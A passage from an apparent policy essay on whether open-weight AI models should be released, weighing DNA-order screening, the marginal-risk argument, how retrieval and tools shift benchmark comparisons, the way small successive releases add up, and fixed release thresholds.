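Screening of physical materials doesn't depend on the model. A company that makes DNA to order can check the order and the customer, whether the customer's information came from a model's weights, a retrieved paper or a university course. Screening is therefore valuable when nobody can tell which source contributed most. Guerra describes it as one of four layers of defence. The others are managing access to information, detecting misuse early, and responding to attacks and identifying who was responsible. She thinks model safeguards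 might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state weapons programme.

### Whether marginal risk should decide

Another view is that a release decision should depend on what a new model adds to those already available. If people can already download an equally capable model, remove its refusals and connect it to the same tools, withholding another one prevents very little. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable models that people can already download. All four are Chinese, so an American developer would not make them unavailable by keeping its own weights private.

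Companies that favour open weights tend to focus on demonstrated risks. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open models let a broad community find weaknesses and develop safeguards, and calls for protections tied to what is "real and demonstrated". It also warns that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the spread of open models because it sells the chips that many of them run on.

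Estimates of marginal risk also depend on how testers treat the existing models. Suppose a new model without refusals scores 75% with retrieval, while an existing model without refusals scores 60% on its own and 72% with retrieval. Comparing the new model with retrieval to the existing one without it suggests that the release adds 15 points. A fair comparison gives both models retrieval, which reduces the difference to three points.

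Tools can narrow or widen the gap between two models. On the fusion benchmark, GPT-5.4 led Gemma 4 by 28.5 points without documents, but by about 15 when both could search the literature. In the *Crucible* tests, tools widened the differences between models. Comparing models without tools could therefore overstate or understate what a release adds.

The main problem with relying on marginal risk is that small additions accumulate, as Wallace and colleagues warned. Suppose the best available open model scores 45%, and ten developers in turn each release a model that scores three points higher than the last. None of them adds much, but the tenth model scores 75%. If 70% was too dangerous at the start, a rule based only on marginal risk would still have allowed all ten releases.

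Such a rule also lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone else. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can, with minimal evaluation, freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The more cautious company could then truthfully say that releasing a similar model adds almost no risk. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes standards with clear thresholds for open release, which would at least prevent the acceptable level of risk from rising with every new model.

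A fixed threshold has the opposite weakness. Once a model above the threshold is public, nobody can recall it, and blocking similar models may deprive researchers of a useful tool without making an attack much harder. Marginal risk better measures what one more release would change, but a government also needs to know the absolute level of risk to decide how much to spend on defences that work against every model, such as screening DNA orders.
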